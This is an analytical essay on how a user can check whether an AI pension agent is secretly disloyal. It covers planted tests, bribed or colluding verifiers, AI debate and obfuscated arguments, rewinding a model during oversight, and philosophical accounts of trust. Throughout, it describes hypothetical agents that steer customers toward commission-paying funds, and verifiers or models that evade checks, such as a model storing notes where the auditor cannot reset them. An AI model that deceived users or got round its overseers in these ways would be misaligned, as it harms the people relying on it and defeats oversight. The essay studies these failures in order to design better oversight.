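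The user doesn't have to be as capable as the verifier for any of this. Ann knows that money is missing because she took it, and she would know this even if she couldn't count. Similarly, the user can know that a copy of an agent is disloyal because someone gave it a secret instruction to favour a certain fund. She couldn't grade such a case by looking at it, but she knows the answer because she knows how the case was made, and creating a fault can be much easier than finding one. She has to observe the planting herself or have the word of whoever did it for her.

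Rahman also answers the worry that the verifier might cut corners in a way that no test would reveal, and in his model this answer ends the regress. If a shortcut never changes the pattern of the verifier's reports, whatever the agents have done, the verifier still catches every violation that full inspection would have caught, so nobody needs to prevent the shortcut. If the shortcut does change the pattern in some situation, that situation can serve as a test.

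### When the verifier recognises the plants

All of this depends on the verifier not knowing which agents are plants. If it can recognise them, it flags those 5, passes the other 95 without inspecting them, and collects its full 100 in rewards. Its record is perfect, but its reports on real agents are worthless. Partial recognition also weakens the incentive to inspect. If the verifier immediately recognises half of the plants, it has on average 97.5 agents left to inspect and only 2.5 more rewards to earn from them.

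| Share of plants recognised without inspection | Smallest reward that makes it inspect the rest |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| 50% | 39 |
| 90% | 191 |
| All | No reward is enough |

The user can't rule out the lower rows by testing, because her verifier may notice differences that she doesn't. She can make plants harder to recognize by starting from a real case and changing as little as possible. But plants also need to resemble the disloyalty she is worried about. A verifier that has learned to look for secret instructions may catch every plant of that kind and never notice an agent that steers through its choice of questions. Raising the reward also gives the verifier more reason to learn what plants look like.

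Someone could also tell the monitor what has been planted. Rahman admits that his contracts are vulnerable to this. In one of his examples, a worker sometimes has secret orders to idle and could tell the monitor about them. Rahman finds payments under which the worker gains nothing by volunteering this information, but says it is impossible to stop the monitor from buying it. In the pension case, the person who prepares the plants could sell the list.

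A supplier that bribes the verifier to overlook a commission reveals that the commission is real, because nobody would offer a bribe to protect a planted one. The user could remedy this by planting bribes as well. Police departments have done something similar by setting up fake gambling operations to see whether officers would offer them protection for money.

### What it costs to buy a verifier

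The standard economic model of such bribes goes back to *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), a working paper published the following year. The model has three levels: a principal who needs the work done, an agent who does it, and a supervisor who reports on the agent. The paper argues that coalitions between members of the organisation can greatly reduce both supervision and honest communication.

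Suppose a supplier will lose $1,000 if the verifier reveals a commission, and the user has promised the verifier $600 for evidence of one. Any bribe between $600 and $1,000 makes both the supplier and the verifier better off. To rule out such a deal, the user has to match the supplier's potential loss by offering $1,000, however little the inspection cost. The user can offer less if bribery is wasteful. For example, if the supplier has to disguise the bribe as favours worth only 60 cents to the verifier for every dollar they cost, $600 is enough.

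However, a supplier usually has many users. If the same commission brings in $1,000 from each of 10,000 users, exposure would cost the supplier $10 million, so it would pay a verifier up to that amount to stay silent. No single pension customer can outbid it. The users could pool their money, or a public body could fine the supplier and give the verifier part of the fine. That would demand less of the public body than certifying agents itself. It would need the money and legal power to reward verifiers, and enough skill to recognise solid evidence.

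*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes bribing a supervisor to misreport what it found from bribing it beforehand to stop looking. Planted tests work much better against bribes to stop looking, because a verifier that has stopped looking also misses the tests and loses the rewards for spotting them. A verifier bribed to misreport can keep looking, collect those rewards, and lie only about the agents whose supplier has paid it.

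Strulovici shows that if everyone involved cares only about money, the user can't solve the problem by rewarding a second verifier for exposing a bribed one, a third for exposing the second, and so on. A monitor who catches another one cheating can offer to keep quiet for money, and the cheat will pay up to the fine he faces, so the reward for exposing him has to be at least as large as the fine. But a large reward tempts the monitor to invent accusations, so he must face a large fine himself if the next monitor catches him doing so. If monitors always investigate and catch 80% of invented accusations, for example, the fine has to be at least 25% larger than the reward, and the next monitor's reward has to be at least as large as that fine. A first reward of 20 then requires rewards of at least 25, 31 and 39, and at least 186 after ten steps.

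Strulovici studies a chain of monitors in which neighbours can strike secret deals. He proves that if rewards and fines have any upper limit, as they must in any society, and if investigations can miss things, none of the monitors will investigate and report truthfully. Under these assumptions, his answer to who guards the guardians is "no one". He takes this as a sign of how much institutions depend on ethical behaviour, such as that of Hurwicz's intervenors. Strulovici notes that using several monitors at each level might make collusion harder, although someone would then have to combine their findings.

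### Several verifiers and one supplier

In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, Laffont and Martimort (1999) find that a government can make collusion easier to prevent by splitting a regulatory task among several regulators, even when all of them are willing to collude with the company they regulate.

A single verifier that holds all the evidence knows how much its silence is worth to the supplier and can demand nearly that much. Suppose instead that one verifier traces the supplier's payments while another examines how it trained the agent. The first verifier's silence is worth $1,000 to the supplier if the second has found nothing, but only $300 if the second has also found something, because the supplier is then in trouble anyway. The first verifier doesn't know which is the case, so $300 is the most it can demand and still be certain that the supplier will accept. The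 user then only has to offer it more than $300 to report what it found.

The result depends on that caution. Laffont and Martimort say it holds under various changes to the model as long as the regulators make only such safe offers. A verifier would ask for $1,000 if it were willing to take a chance, or if it had learned from the other verifier that the other had found nothing.

The price of bribing the verifiers rises more directly if each can find the whole commission by itself, because the supplier then has to bribe all of them. Suppose there are ten, and the user offers $1,000 to the first that produces evidence. The supplier must pay each of them at least $1,000, or $10,000 in all, while the user never pays more than $1,000. For the supplier with $10 million at stake, having ten verifiers reduces the reward the user must offer from $10 million to $1 million. Rahman notes that the US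 Department of Justice similarly gives immunity to the first firm in a cartel that comes forward with evidence.

The user must be able to recognise genuine evidence, or the verifiers will race to fabricate it. If she can afford only one verifier, she can still get some of the benefit of having several by picking it at random and keeping her choice secret. A supplier that wants to be safe would then have to bribe all ten candidates in advance.

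Bribing ten verifiers is expensive for a supplier, but much cheaper if they share an owner. Suppose three verifiers each check the agent directly, with the same error rates as before. Suppose also that 10% of agents are disloyal, that there is a 20% chance the supplier has bought any given verifier, and that honest mistakes are independent. If the supplier buys each verifier independently of the others, an agent that passes all three checks has a 0.6% chance of being disloyal. If it buys either all three or none, the chance is 2.5%, hardly better than the 2.9% from a chain of three.

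To benefit from several verifiers, the user has to find out who owns each one, who pays it, and what else it sells to the supplier. A journalist or a public register can supply these facts, and the user can understand them without understanding pensions. But secret payments won't appear in a register, and a supplier that only hints at future business may not have to pay anything until long after the verifier has reported.

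## Theory of competition between verifiers before a weaker judge

Hiring several verifiers makes bribery expensive, but eventually two of them will contradict each other. The user must then decide which to believe, though both know more than she does. If she could do this reliably, she would not need to know whether any particular verifier was honest, as long as someone else was able and motivated to expose each false claim. The regress would end with the user as judge. Computer scientists have worked out how little such a judge needs to check, and economists have studied what incentives the rivals need.

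### Narrowing a dispute to a single step

Suppose two computers run the same program on the same data and report different results. The program takes 1,048,576 steps, and the judge can carry out one step herself but not a million. She asks both computers for the contents of their memory after step 524,288. If the contents match, the computers diverged in the second half of the program. If they differ, the computers diverged in the first half. Either way, the disputed stretch is now half as long. After 20 halvings it is a single step, and the computers' memory contents match before that step but not after it. She carries out the step and rejects any computer that got it wrong.

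Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, developed this kind of procedure for customers who rent computing power from companies they don't trust. The customer gets the right answer as long as at least one company is honest, even if she doesn't know which one. An honest company never loses a dispute, because it carries out every step correctly. If ten companies give ten different answers, she can set two against each other, drop the loser and repeat, which takes at most nine disputes.

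A computer's memory is too large to send back and forth, so the companies send short fingerprints of it. The method also assumes that nobody can find two different memory contents with the same fingerprint. Canetti and colleagues built a prototype that worked with ordinary Windows programs. According to *Refereed Learning* (2025), a commercial application now uses a protocol of this type to give competing, self-interested parties a reason to tell the truth.

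A language model's reply also comes out of a long computation, so this could settle part of the pension case. Suppose the supplier has published a fingerprint of its agent and fixed the random numbers used to generate the agent's replies. Two rival companies with copies of the agent could then establish whether it recommends the expensive fund when given her file. She would learn that nobody had secretly used a different agent for her, but not whether the published agent was loyal, because an agent built to steer customers could pass the same check.

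### Debate between AI systems

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) extended the idea from programs to arguments. Two AI systems each state an answer to a question and then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. The paper proposed debate mainly as a way to train AI systems, which could later answer questions without debating, but a user could also stage a debate about a recommendation she has already received.

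Suppose one debater, Alice, defends the expensive fund. Her opponent, Bob, replies that its charges will cost the user $56,000 by the time she retires. Alice answers that the fund's guarantee protects the user against a crash just before retirement. Bob points to a clause in the policy that guarantees only the $100,000 the user starts with. The fund should have grown to $344,000 by retirement, so it would have to lose over 70% of its value before the guarantee paid anything. The user can read the clause herself, although she might never have thought to look for it.

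If each debater can choose from ten points at every turn, there are 10,000 possible debates of four statements, and the judge has read only one. She can still learn about the others from it if both debaters chose their best point each time. In that case, if Alice had a better reply than the one about a crash, she would have used it.

To see how far debate could go, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a simple program. Alone, the program can answer only questions it can solve in a reasonable time. If a more powerful system gives it solutions, it can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, like a sudoku. With two debaters who play perfectly, it can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. ("Reasonable" means that the time or memory grows no faster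 than some fixed power of the length of the question.) One such question is who would win from a given position in Go if the number of turns is limited. Nobody could examine every possible continuation, but a beginner can watch two perfect players finish the game and count the score.

PSPACE also includes questions about very large numbers of cases. Suppose Alice states how many of a supplier's 1,048,576 customers ended up in a fund that pays it a commission, and splits that total into a figure for each half of the list. If the total is false, at least one of the two figures must be false, and Bob points to it. They repeat this with the half he picks, and after twenty rounds they are arguing about one customer, whose record the judge looks up. The debate is useless if the supplier can forge that record, and Irving and colleagues stress that the judge has to be able to rely on what she is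 finally shown.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that, for any question debate can settle, the number of look-ups the judge needs grows at most with the logarithm of the question's size, so doubling the size adds only a few.

Perfect play is a demanding assumption because it allows both debaters unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues hope that debaters who play nearly perfectly will also be honest, but call this hope "far from a solid argument". Their central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they think needs testing by experiment in each setting. The claim also requires opponents of roughly equal strength, because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob can't refute. In training, two copies of the same model can debate each other as equals, but they will tend to overlook the same things. Outside training, a supplier's debater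 may be much stronger than anything a consumer group can afford.

The judge can also fail. If the user firmly believes that a guarantee is always prudent, Alice can base her argument on that belief, and Bob may not be able to change the user's mind.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Refuting a lie can be harder than telling it, even when the opponent knows it is a lie. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime. A quick test shows that it isn't but doesn't reveal its factors, which may be practically impossible to find. Alice divides the possible factors, up to the square root of the number, into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. If the number is the product of two large primes, exactly one of these claims is false. Her opponent, Bob, knows this but doesn't know which claim to attack. If he guesses correctly, Alice divides that range into ten again, so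 he would have to guess correctly about 300 times in a row.

Beth Barnes described this problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020, after it came up in experiments. It doesn't affect the two computers, because an honest computer has carried out every step and can identify the other's error. But it could easily affect pensions. Alice might justify the guarantee with a calculation that rests on ten assumptions about markets, inflation and the user's health. Bob might run his own simulations and find that the guarantee is worth far less, without being able to tell which of her assumptions is wrong.

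One remedy is to make the debaters write out their whole argument in steps that a person can judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) shows that the debater with the correct answer can then expect the higher payoff even with limited computing time. But this gives up much of the advantage of debate, which was that nobody had to produce the whole argument.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice still breaks her case into smaller claims, but Bob only has to estimate how likely they are to be true, separately and together. Alice then picks one claim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach something a person can judge. Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she was right about its direction, and loses if she was wrong.

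For the 600-digit number, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He therefore gives each claim a 90% chance of being true and Alice's conclusion, which requires all ten, no chance. Suppose Alice picks a claim at random and says that 90% is too low, and assume for simplicity that the judge can immediately settle whether the claim is true. She gains 0.1 if it is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so on average she gains nothing. She could do better only if she knew where the factor was.

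Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against any dishonest Alice with computing effort comparable to hers. (Their bound on his effort grows roughly eightfold with each extra claim she makes at the same level, so she has to split her case into a few claims at a time.)

However, a dishonest Bob can use the same tactic against a true argument. Suppose all ten claims are true, but he insists that one is false and nobody can tell which. Each of his estimates is only ten percentage points off, but together they make a true conclusion look false. Honest Alice can gain a little by pointing out one of these small errors, and the stakes rise each round so that her later gains can outweigh her earlier losses. How steeply the stakes must rise depends on how sensitive her argument is to small errors.

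The number ρ measures this sensitivity. If each claim has at most a probability p of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρp of being wrong. For a chain of ten claims that must all hold, ρ is 10, because a 10% chance of error in each can be enough to make the conclusion certainly false. If the conclusion needs only a majority of the evidence, and 40 of 60 studies support it, ten of those 40 would have to be wrong for the majority to disappear. It therefore takes a 25% chance of error in each to make the conclusion certainly false, and ρ is 4. If only 31 of the 60 support it, one error is enough, and ρ is 31.

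An honest Alice is guaranteed to win only if she can find an argument whose ρ is no higher than the rules of the debate allow. Bob's guarantee against a dishonest Alice doesn't depend on this. The procedure therefore errs towards rejecting claims, including some true ones. (An earlier version of the proof used a faulty definition of stability, which three of the six authors later corrected.)

For the pension user, this could mean turning down a guarantee that would have suited her. If the evidence was split 31 to 29, the mistake may not matter much, since the two funds were probably about equally good for her. The mistake matters more if the case for the guarantee depends on every claim in a long chain of true claims, because the guarantee may then be worth a great deal to her.

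### Questioning one model many times

All these procedures need at least one truthful participant. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement by rewinding the AI model, which cannot be done with a person. Whoever runs the model can save its state, ask it a question, restore the saved state and ask a different question, which the model answers with no memory of the first.

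Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an agent steers its customers. The answer follows by a fixed formula from a million small judgements about past conversations, such as whether the agent mentioned the charges. A person could make any one of these judgements but not all of them. An AI model claims to have made them all and reports the result. The auditor asks for a few of its judgements, chosen at random, and compares them with a person's. A dishonest model could make up each answer to fit what the auditor had already asked, so before each question the auditor restores the model to the moment when it had just fixed all its answers. The model then can't adapt one answer to another. The auditor checks the model's calculation of the result in a similar way.

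A few checks are enough only if the result is robust, meaning that it would stay the same even if a small share of the judgements were wrong. Suppose the result would change only if more than 5% of the judgements were wrong. A model that reports a false result but does the rest of the calculation correctly must then have given more than 5% false judgements. Ninety random checks would miss all of these less than 1% of the time, whether there are a million judgements or a billion.

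Guan and colleagues tested the procedure on a majority vote over 67 million judgements from a small program that recognises handwritten digits. The procedure checked about 80 of the judgements, but proving the result took the software about 60 times as long as computing it. The researchers admit that sampling the judgements directly would have estimated the vote just as well, without any proof. The procedure would be useful for more complicated formulas, but the test didn't include any.

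The auditor no longer needs a truthful model, but does need control of the machine the model runs on. If the model can save information for later use somewhere that the auditor doesn't restore, the procedure's guarantee fails. The pension user has no such control, because the supplier runs the agent on its own computers, so she would have to trust an auditor who had a copy of the agent. The procedure also suits questions about many customers better than questions about her. Whether she needs a guarantee may depend on two or three facts about her job and health, and then a single wrong judgement can change the result.

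### What rival advocates reveal

The honest party in these procedures always speaks up, but a self-interested one might prefer to stay silent. For example, a seller might offer a guarantee graded from 1, which is worthless, to 5. He can prove its grade and can't fake a higher one, but he can also say nothing. A shrewd buyer treats silence as a bad sign. The seller of a grade 5 guarantee will prove its grade, so silence means grade 4 at best. The seller of a grade 4 guarantee will then prove its grade too, and so on down the scale. Only the seller of a grade 1 guarantee has nothing to gain by speaking, so the buyer can infer that a silent seller is offering grade 1. A naive buyer assumes that an unlabelled guarantee is average, so sellers of grades 1 and 2 can pass theirs off as grade 3 by staying silent.

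Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied information of this kind, which people can hide but not fake. They found that a sophisticated and well-informed decision-maker may learn everything relevant even without competition between the parties. Competition is not generally enough for a decision-maker who is naive or poorly informed. For example, if both sellers have grade 2 guarantees, both are happy to say nothing. Competition is enough when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because somebody with proof then wants to stop the user whenever she is about to make a mistake.

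An index-fund company and a company that sells managed funds have opposed interests on charges. If one verifier works for each, the customer will probably hear about both the commission and the clause in the policy. But she might do better to pay off her mortgage than to buy either fund, and both companies would lose by telling her so. To hear about it, she would need a third party that gains if she pays off her mortgage, or one with no interest in the matter.

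*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why opposed advocates can also be cheaper than one impartial investigator. Suppose it costs $100 to search for evidence in favour of the guarantee and another $100 to search for evidence against it. Each search succeeds 40% of the time, independently of the other. The user can't see how hard anyone searches, so she can only base payment on her decision. She buys the guaranteed fund if she sees only evidence in favour, and the cheap fund if she sees only evidence against. If she sees both kinds or neither, she splits her money.

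An impartial investigator is paid if the judge reaches a clear decision for either side. Once he has found evidence for one side, he has every reason to stop, because evidence for the other side would cancel it and he would lose his reward. Even if he has to decide in advance whether to do one search or two, the judge must offer him $1,250 to make him do both, and she pays $600 on average. With two advocates, each paid only when their own side wins, offering each about $417 is enough. Each wins 24% of the time, so she pays $200 in total on average, exactly what the searches cost. *Partisan Advocates* finds that experts who already favour a side cost less than impartial ones, especially as advocates.

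The saving has a drawback, since each advocate will hide anything that helps the other side. If the advocate for the guarantee finds evidence against it, the user hears of it only if the other advocate finds it too. Advocates also have to compete for the user's decision, because verifiers that compete for the supplier's business, as credit-rating agencies compete for the business of the companies they rate, have a reason to please the supplier.

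Evidence can be useful even if people can fake it and the judge can't spot a forgery, provided that faking it is expensive. Sanchirico's *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties* models a party whose fine depends on whether it presents certain evidence, and whose cost of producing that evidence depends on how it has behaved. For instance, a regulator could fine any supplier that doesn't produce five years of complete accounts. An honest supplier might spend $5,000 on them, whereas one with hidden commissions might have to spend $200,000 on a convincing false set. If the fine is higher than $5,000 and the commissions bring in less than $200,000, taking them and faking the accounts doesn't pay.

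### Pension disputes the user can settle

Competition helps the user only as far as the rivals can reduce their dispute to something she can judge.

| Dispute | What the rivals can narrow it down to | Can she settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Did the supplier receive a commission? | A payment in a bank's records | Yes, if she trusts the records |
| Did the agent keep quiet about charges? | A passage in the conversation | Yes |
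| Was the same guarantee available for less? | The terms of two funds | Yes |
| Would the agent have recommended something else if there had been no commission? | Two runs of a frozen copy, one without the commission | Yes, if an honest party can repeat the runs |
| Is the guarantee worth half a percentage point a year to her? | A forecast of the markets and how much she would mind a loss | Only the second part |

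It is much easier to prove that the supplier received a commission than that it didn't, because one payment is enough to show that it did, while no single record can rule out every payment. If a rival has searched hard for a payment and found nothing, that is some evidence that there wasn't one. The evidence is stronger the more the rival would have gained by finding a payment.

She can partly judge whether a fund was the best choice. To refute the claim that it was the best of several hundred, a rival only has to name a better one. If the rival's fund has the same guarantee and a lower charge, she can easily see that it is better. But if one fund costs less and the other protects her more, the debaters will end up arguing about how likely a crash is before she retires. Neither can show her the answer. Both may be honest and still disagree, and she will tend to believe whichever of them argues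 better.

Even if she could show that the fund was a bad choice, this would not prove disloyalty, because loyal agents make mistakes too. To tell disloyalty from error, someone would have to look at many customers. If the agent's mistakes usually earn the supplier a commission, they are probably not accidents. Debaters can settle how often a commission was paid by halving the list of customers, but they would still have to argue about whether each recommendation was a mistake. It is easier to count only the cases where the same guarantee was available for less, but this misses any steering that could be explained away by a difference between the funds, as in the pension example.

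### What collusion does

If two colluding computers report the same false result, there is no dispute and the judge never checks anything. They can also stage a dispute. Suppose the first makes an error late in the computation and the second makes one early. The halving leads the judge to a step that the second got wrong, so she rejects that computer's result and accepts the first's, which is also false but now appears to have survived a challenge. Winning a dispute is therefore evidence that a result is correct only if the loser was trying to win.

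Debate offers some protection against collusion, because one side's gain is the other's loss and the two together can't gain from a deal. Irving and colleagues therefore reject rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, since the two could then tell matching lies and both collect the reward. But the protection covers only rewards within the debate. If the winner gets $100 but a win for Bob would cost the supplier $10,000, the supplier can easily pay Bob to lose. If one company runs both debaters, it collects the same total whoever wins, so it has no reason to make them compete. Prover-estimator debate has the same weakness, since a bribed Bob can give high probabilities to Alice's false claims.

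Rewinding prevents collusion between the two parties by removing the second. But the supplier could still bribe the auditor who controls the machine to leave the model a place for its notes. Opposed advocates are especially vulnerable to bribery because each side's evidence depends on one person. A supplier can keep evidence against the guarantee from the user just by bribing the advocate whose job is to find it.

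The obvious defence is to let more people make challenges, since the supplier then has to buy off all of them. This helps much less if the challengers share an owner, as with any panel of verifiers.

Even honest challengers need a financial incentive to check claims. If a check costs $10 and exposing a false claim earns $1,000, checking pays only while more than one claim in a hundred is false. Once suppliers lie less often than that, challengers stop checking, and lying becomes profitable again. Irving and colleagues worry about a similar cycle in training, in which both debaters become honest and forget how to catch lies, and then one starts lying again and wins for a while. Rahman's planted tests would help. If one claim in fifty were a deliberate falsehood that challengers couldn't recognise as a plant, checking every claim would pay even if no supplier lied.

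## Arguments for accepting trust that cannot be verified

Every arrangement described so far leaves the user relying on someone she hasn't checked. Planted tests depend on whoever plants them, a dispute about commissions depends on the bank's records, and rival verifiers help only if they actually compete. Several philosophers argue that this is normal for anyone who knows less than the people she depends on, and that relying on them can be reasonable. They make a good case that she will have to trust somebody, but a weaker one that she should trust this particular agent. She also has to decide how much to entrust to it.

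### Believing what others have evidence for

Most of what people believe rests on evidence somebody else holds. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) gives the example of a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups searched more than two million pictures for the 47 events the paper reported. No single author could have done all this, and many would not have known how the team arrived at a given number. If people could rationally believe only what they personally had evidence for, even the authors could not rationally believe their own paper.

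Hardwig concludes that a person can have good reason to believe a claim just because she has good reason to think that someone else has the evidence for it. The chain of trust must end with someone who has that evidence. If she asks other experts about her expert, she extends and refines her reliance on experts but does not end it.

He also argues that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself, because a person who insisted on judging everything would end up with cruder beliefs, and even a lesser expert's opinion is better than a layman's. But the claim about lesser experts assumes that the expert is honest. A brilliant pension adviser on commission could do worse for a client than a fund picked at random, even though a mediocre but honest adviser may well beat the client's own guess.

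Hardwig accepts that a layman may refuse to defer to an expert who has an interest in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. He adds that bias matters less among peers, because they can test each other's arguments and will discover it. His case for deference is therefore strongest where an expert has peers who check his work. If only other AI systems can follow an agent's reasoning, the user needs some reason to think that those systems would notice the agent's bias and tell her.

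### Trust as accepted vulnerability

*Trust and Antitrust* (Baier, 1986) defines trust, to a first approximation, as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". This is more than reliance. Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits as a clock, but if he had slept in one day they would have been disappointed, not betrayed. By this definition, the rewards and fines that economists propose for verifiers produce reliance more than trust. Users may only need to rely on an AI agent. But Baier counts firms among those we can trust, so the firm that supplies the agent could still betray them.

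People accept being vulnerable to those they trust because anyone able to look after something is also able to harm it. They also have to leave the people they trust some discretion. Baier lets her plumber decide how to clear the drains, because she would have to be a competent plumber herself to list the methods he may use. Similarly, a user who could write down which fund to buy and when would hardly need an agent.

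Baier points out that discretion also lets people who act incompetently or against our interests pass this off as an honest use of their judgement, keep our trust, and harm us further. A supplier whose agent recommends a guarantee to earn the commission can do this. A contract leaves less room for abuse, but Baier says that people who rely on contracts take fewer risks "for the sake of lesser goods". An agent that may only buy the cheapest fund is fairly safe, but it cannot help a woman who needs a guarantee.

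Baier also proposes a moral test for trust, which the user could use for practical purposes. A relationship passes if each side could learn what the other is relying on without this undermining the trust. If the supplier relies on the user not knowing about a commission, the relationship fails, because she would leave if she found out. It also fails if she relies on the supplier not knowing that she checks only charges, because a supplier that knew this could steer her in some other way. It passes if she relies on the supplier earning the same whichever fund she buys, because both sides can know this without weakening the trust.

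### Checks that move trust somewhere else

In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), excerpts from her Reith Lectures for the BBC, the philosopher Onora O'Neill says there is "no complete answer" to the question of who will guard the guardians. She asks whether the auditors who scrutinise accounts, the examiners who mark papers and the police who investigate crimes are themselves trustworthy. However elaborate the safeguards, at some point we just have to trust.

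A check is still useful if it moves the user's trust to a more trustworthy party, for example from one with a reason to cheat her to one without. In the earlier example, an honest verifier reduced the chance of a disloyal agent from 10% to 2.3%, although nobody had verified the verifier.

A bad check can also do harm. O'Neill describes how performance indicators gave British schools a reason to choose easier exams, and hospitals a reason to concentrate on the procedures that shortened their waiting lists fastest. If a verifier graded pension agents by their users' average charges, suppliers would have a similar reason to make agents that recommend cheap funds to people who need a guarantee.

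*The Audit Society* (1997), by the accounting scholar Michael Power, describes how auditing spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and other institutions. Power calls many audits rituals of verification that produce more comfort than knowledge, partly because auditors often examine an organisation's systems of control instead of its work. Such an auditor could confirm that an AI supplier has a loyalty policy, a committee and complete records without asking whether the guarantee suited anyone who bought it. Comfort is dangerous if it leads a user to entrust more to the agent. A pass from a corrupt verifier, for example, may make her feel safe enough to hand over her savings.

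Power mocks excessive checking with a story about four people who come to load trucks and hire a fifth to monitor them in case one slacks (quoted in Times Higher Education's *In checking, we trust*). But in an article for The Independent, he wrote that society needs audits, often very demanding ones, because fraud and waste tend to flourish without strict external oversight. He objected that a narrow kind of audit had displaced other kinds of accountability. O'Neill wants professionals to explain their work to independent people with the time and experience to judge it.

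### Choosing between experts without being one

Hardwig admits that a layman has no method for deciding whom to believe when the best experts disagree. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to decide. The table applies them to AI systems that know more about pensions than the user does.

| Evidence | What it can tell the user | How well it works with more capable AI systems |
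|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | Whether one side can answer the other's objections | Poorly, unless the dispute comes down to something she can look up, because a capable system can answer almost any objection fluently |
| Agreement from other experts | Whether others have reached the same view | Poorly, if the systems share an owner or learned from the same material |
| Assessments of the experts, including credentials | Whether competent people rate them highly | Only as well as she can trust the assessor |
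| The experts' interests and biases | Who gains from each answer | Fairly well, because she can understand a payment without understanding pensions, but she won't see hidden ones |
| The experts' track records | How often they have been right | Well for results she sees soon, poorly for results in thirty years |

Goldman's example of a track record is the prediction of an eclipse. A novice who can't calculate an eclipse can still see on the day whether the astronomer was right. Her pension agent makes some predictions she can check in the same way, such as her tax bill for next year. Because thousands of people may use the same agent, a consumer group could collect more results in a month than a human adviser produces in a career. However, the record covers only one version of the agent, which the supplier can replace overnight. Accurate predictions also don't show that the agent is loyal,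 because it could get every tax bill right and still steer her towards the expensive fund.

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he tells them. The tenth follower adds nothing to the case for the guru's opinion, because he would have agreed even if it had been false. O'Neill similarly points out that reading extra copies of the same newspaper makes a story no more credible. The value of a second system's agreement therefore depends on how likely it would have been to object if the first had been wrong. AI models often would have been unlikely to object, so their agreement is weak evidence. Disagreement is more useful, since it shows that at least one of them is wrong.

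### Blind trust, habit and the rare large betrayal

None of the three philosophers recommends trusting just anyone, though suppliers would welcome that conclusion. Hardwig comes close to inviting it when he says that rationality sometimes consists in accepting "passively and uncritically" what we are given to believe. O'Neill wants trust to grow out of active inquiry, unlike the blind trust of small children. For Baier, trust is rational only if the user has no reason to suspect that the trusted party has strong motives against being trustworthy, or if she is confident that other motives will outweigh them. A commission is a reason for suspicion, so the user should look for one before she trusts the agent, and rely on trust only for what she can't find out.

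Habit is a harder problem, because after ten years with an agent she may have forgotten how her accounts work, and the human adviser she once used may have retired. She could go on using an agent that she had come to suspect, since, as Baier remarks, "we can still rely where we no longer trust". Her continued use would not show that she trusted it, because, as O'Neill says, what people do when they have no choice is poor evidence of trust. Shevchenko (2024), in *On epistemic dependence*, warns that people who accept such dependence uncritically may end up with knowledge but no understanding. She might know which fund to hold without knowing why, and then fail to notice when a new job or an illness made it the wrong one.

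She can prepare for this by keeping copies of her records, checking that another supplier's agent can read them, and switching agents once as a test while nothing is wrong. These steps preserve her ability to leave, but not the understanding she would need to judge when to leave.

The third objection is that years of loyal service are weak evidence of how an agent will act on the one occasion when betrayal would benefit it. Suppose there is a 4% chance that a user's agent is disloyal, and that a disloyal agent would cheat on 1% of small purchases in a way she could see. After 100 honest purchases the chance drops to 1.5%, and after 300 to 0.2%. But if a disloyal agent would cheat only on her pension, the chance stays at 4% however many purchases are honest. She can't tell from the purchases which kind of disloyalty to worry about.

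This objection has no full reply, but Baier's account suggests a partial one. She treats trust as a three-part relation, in which one person trusts another with something in particular. O'Neill similarly says that she might trust her bank with her current account but not with her life savings. So the user can accept that honest purchases justify trusting the agent with purchases, and decide separately what else to trust it with.

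### How large a loss the user can accept

Suppose a loyal agent would leave a user 100 better off than managing alone, and that after every available check there is still a 4% chance that the agent is disloyal, as in the earlier example of an agent passed by a verifier that the supplier may have bought. On average, 24 of 25 such agents would be loyal, and they would gain their users 2,400 in total. Delegation is therefore worthwhile on average only if the one disloyal agent leaves its user less than 2,400 worse off.

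If *p* is the chance of disloyalty, the largest acceptable loss is the gain multiplied by (1 − *p*)/*p*. At the 10% chance she faced before consulting any verifier, the limit would be 900. With a pass from a verifier she knew to be honest, it would be over 4,200.

She can also use the rule to work out the highest chance of disloyalty she could tolerate, which is the gain from a loyal agent divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from a disloyal one. Suppose she would choose a middling fund on her own and retire with $380,000. With the earlier figures, a loyal agent would get her $400,000 and a disloyal one $344,000, so she could gain $20,000 or lose $36,000. On average, she gains by delegating as long as the chance of disloyalty is below about 36%. The hidden commission is a serious wrong, but the risk of it isn't a good reason to do without the agent.

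The answer changes if the agent can also move her money. A disloyal agent could then take everything, so she would be risking $380,000 to gain $20,000, and the highest chance of disloyalty she could tolerate falls to 5%. At 4%, the rule still narrowly favours delegation. Most people would refuse this bet, and they would be right, because a penniless old age is more than nineteen times as bad as an extra $20,000 is good. The gain and the loss should therefore measure how much each outcome matters to her, not just the money.

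### Limiting what a disloyal agent can do

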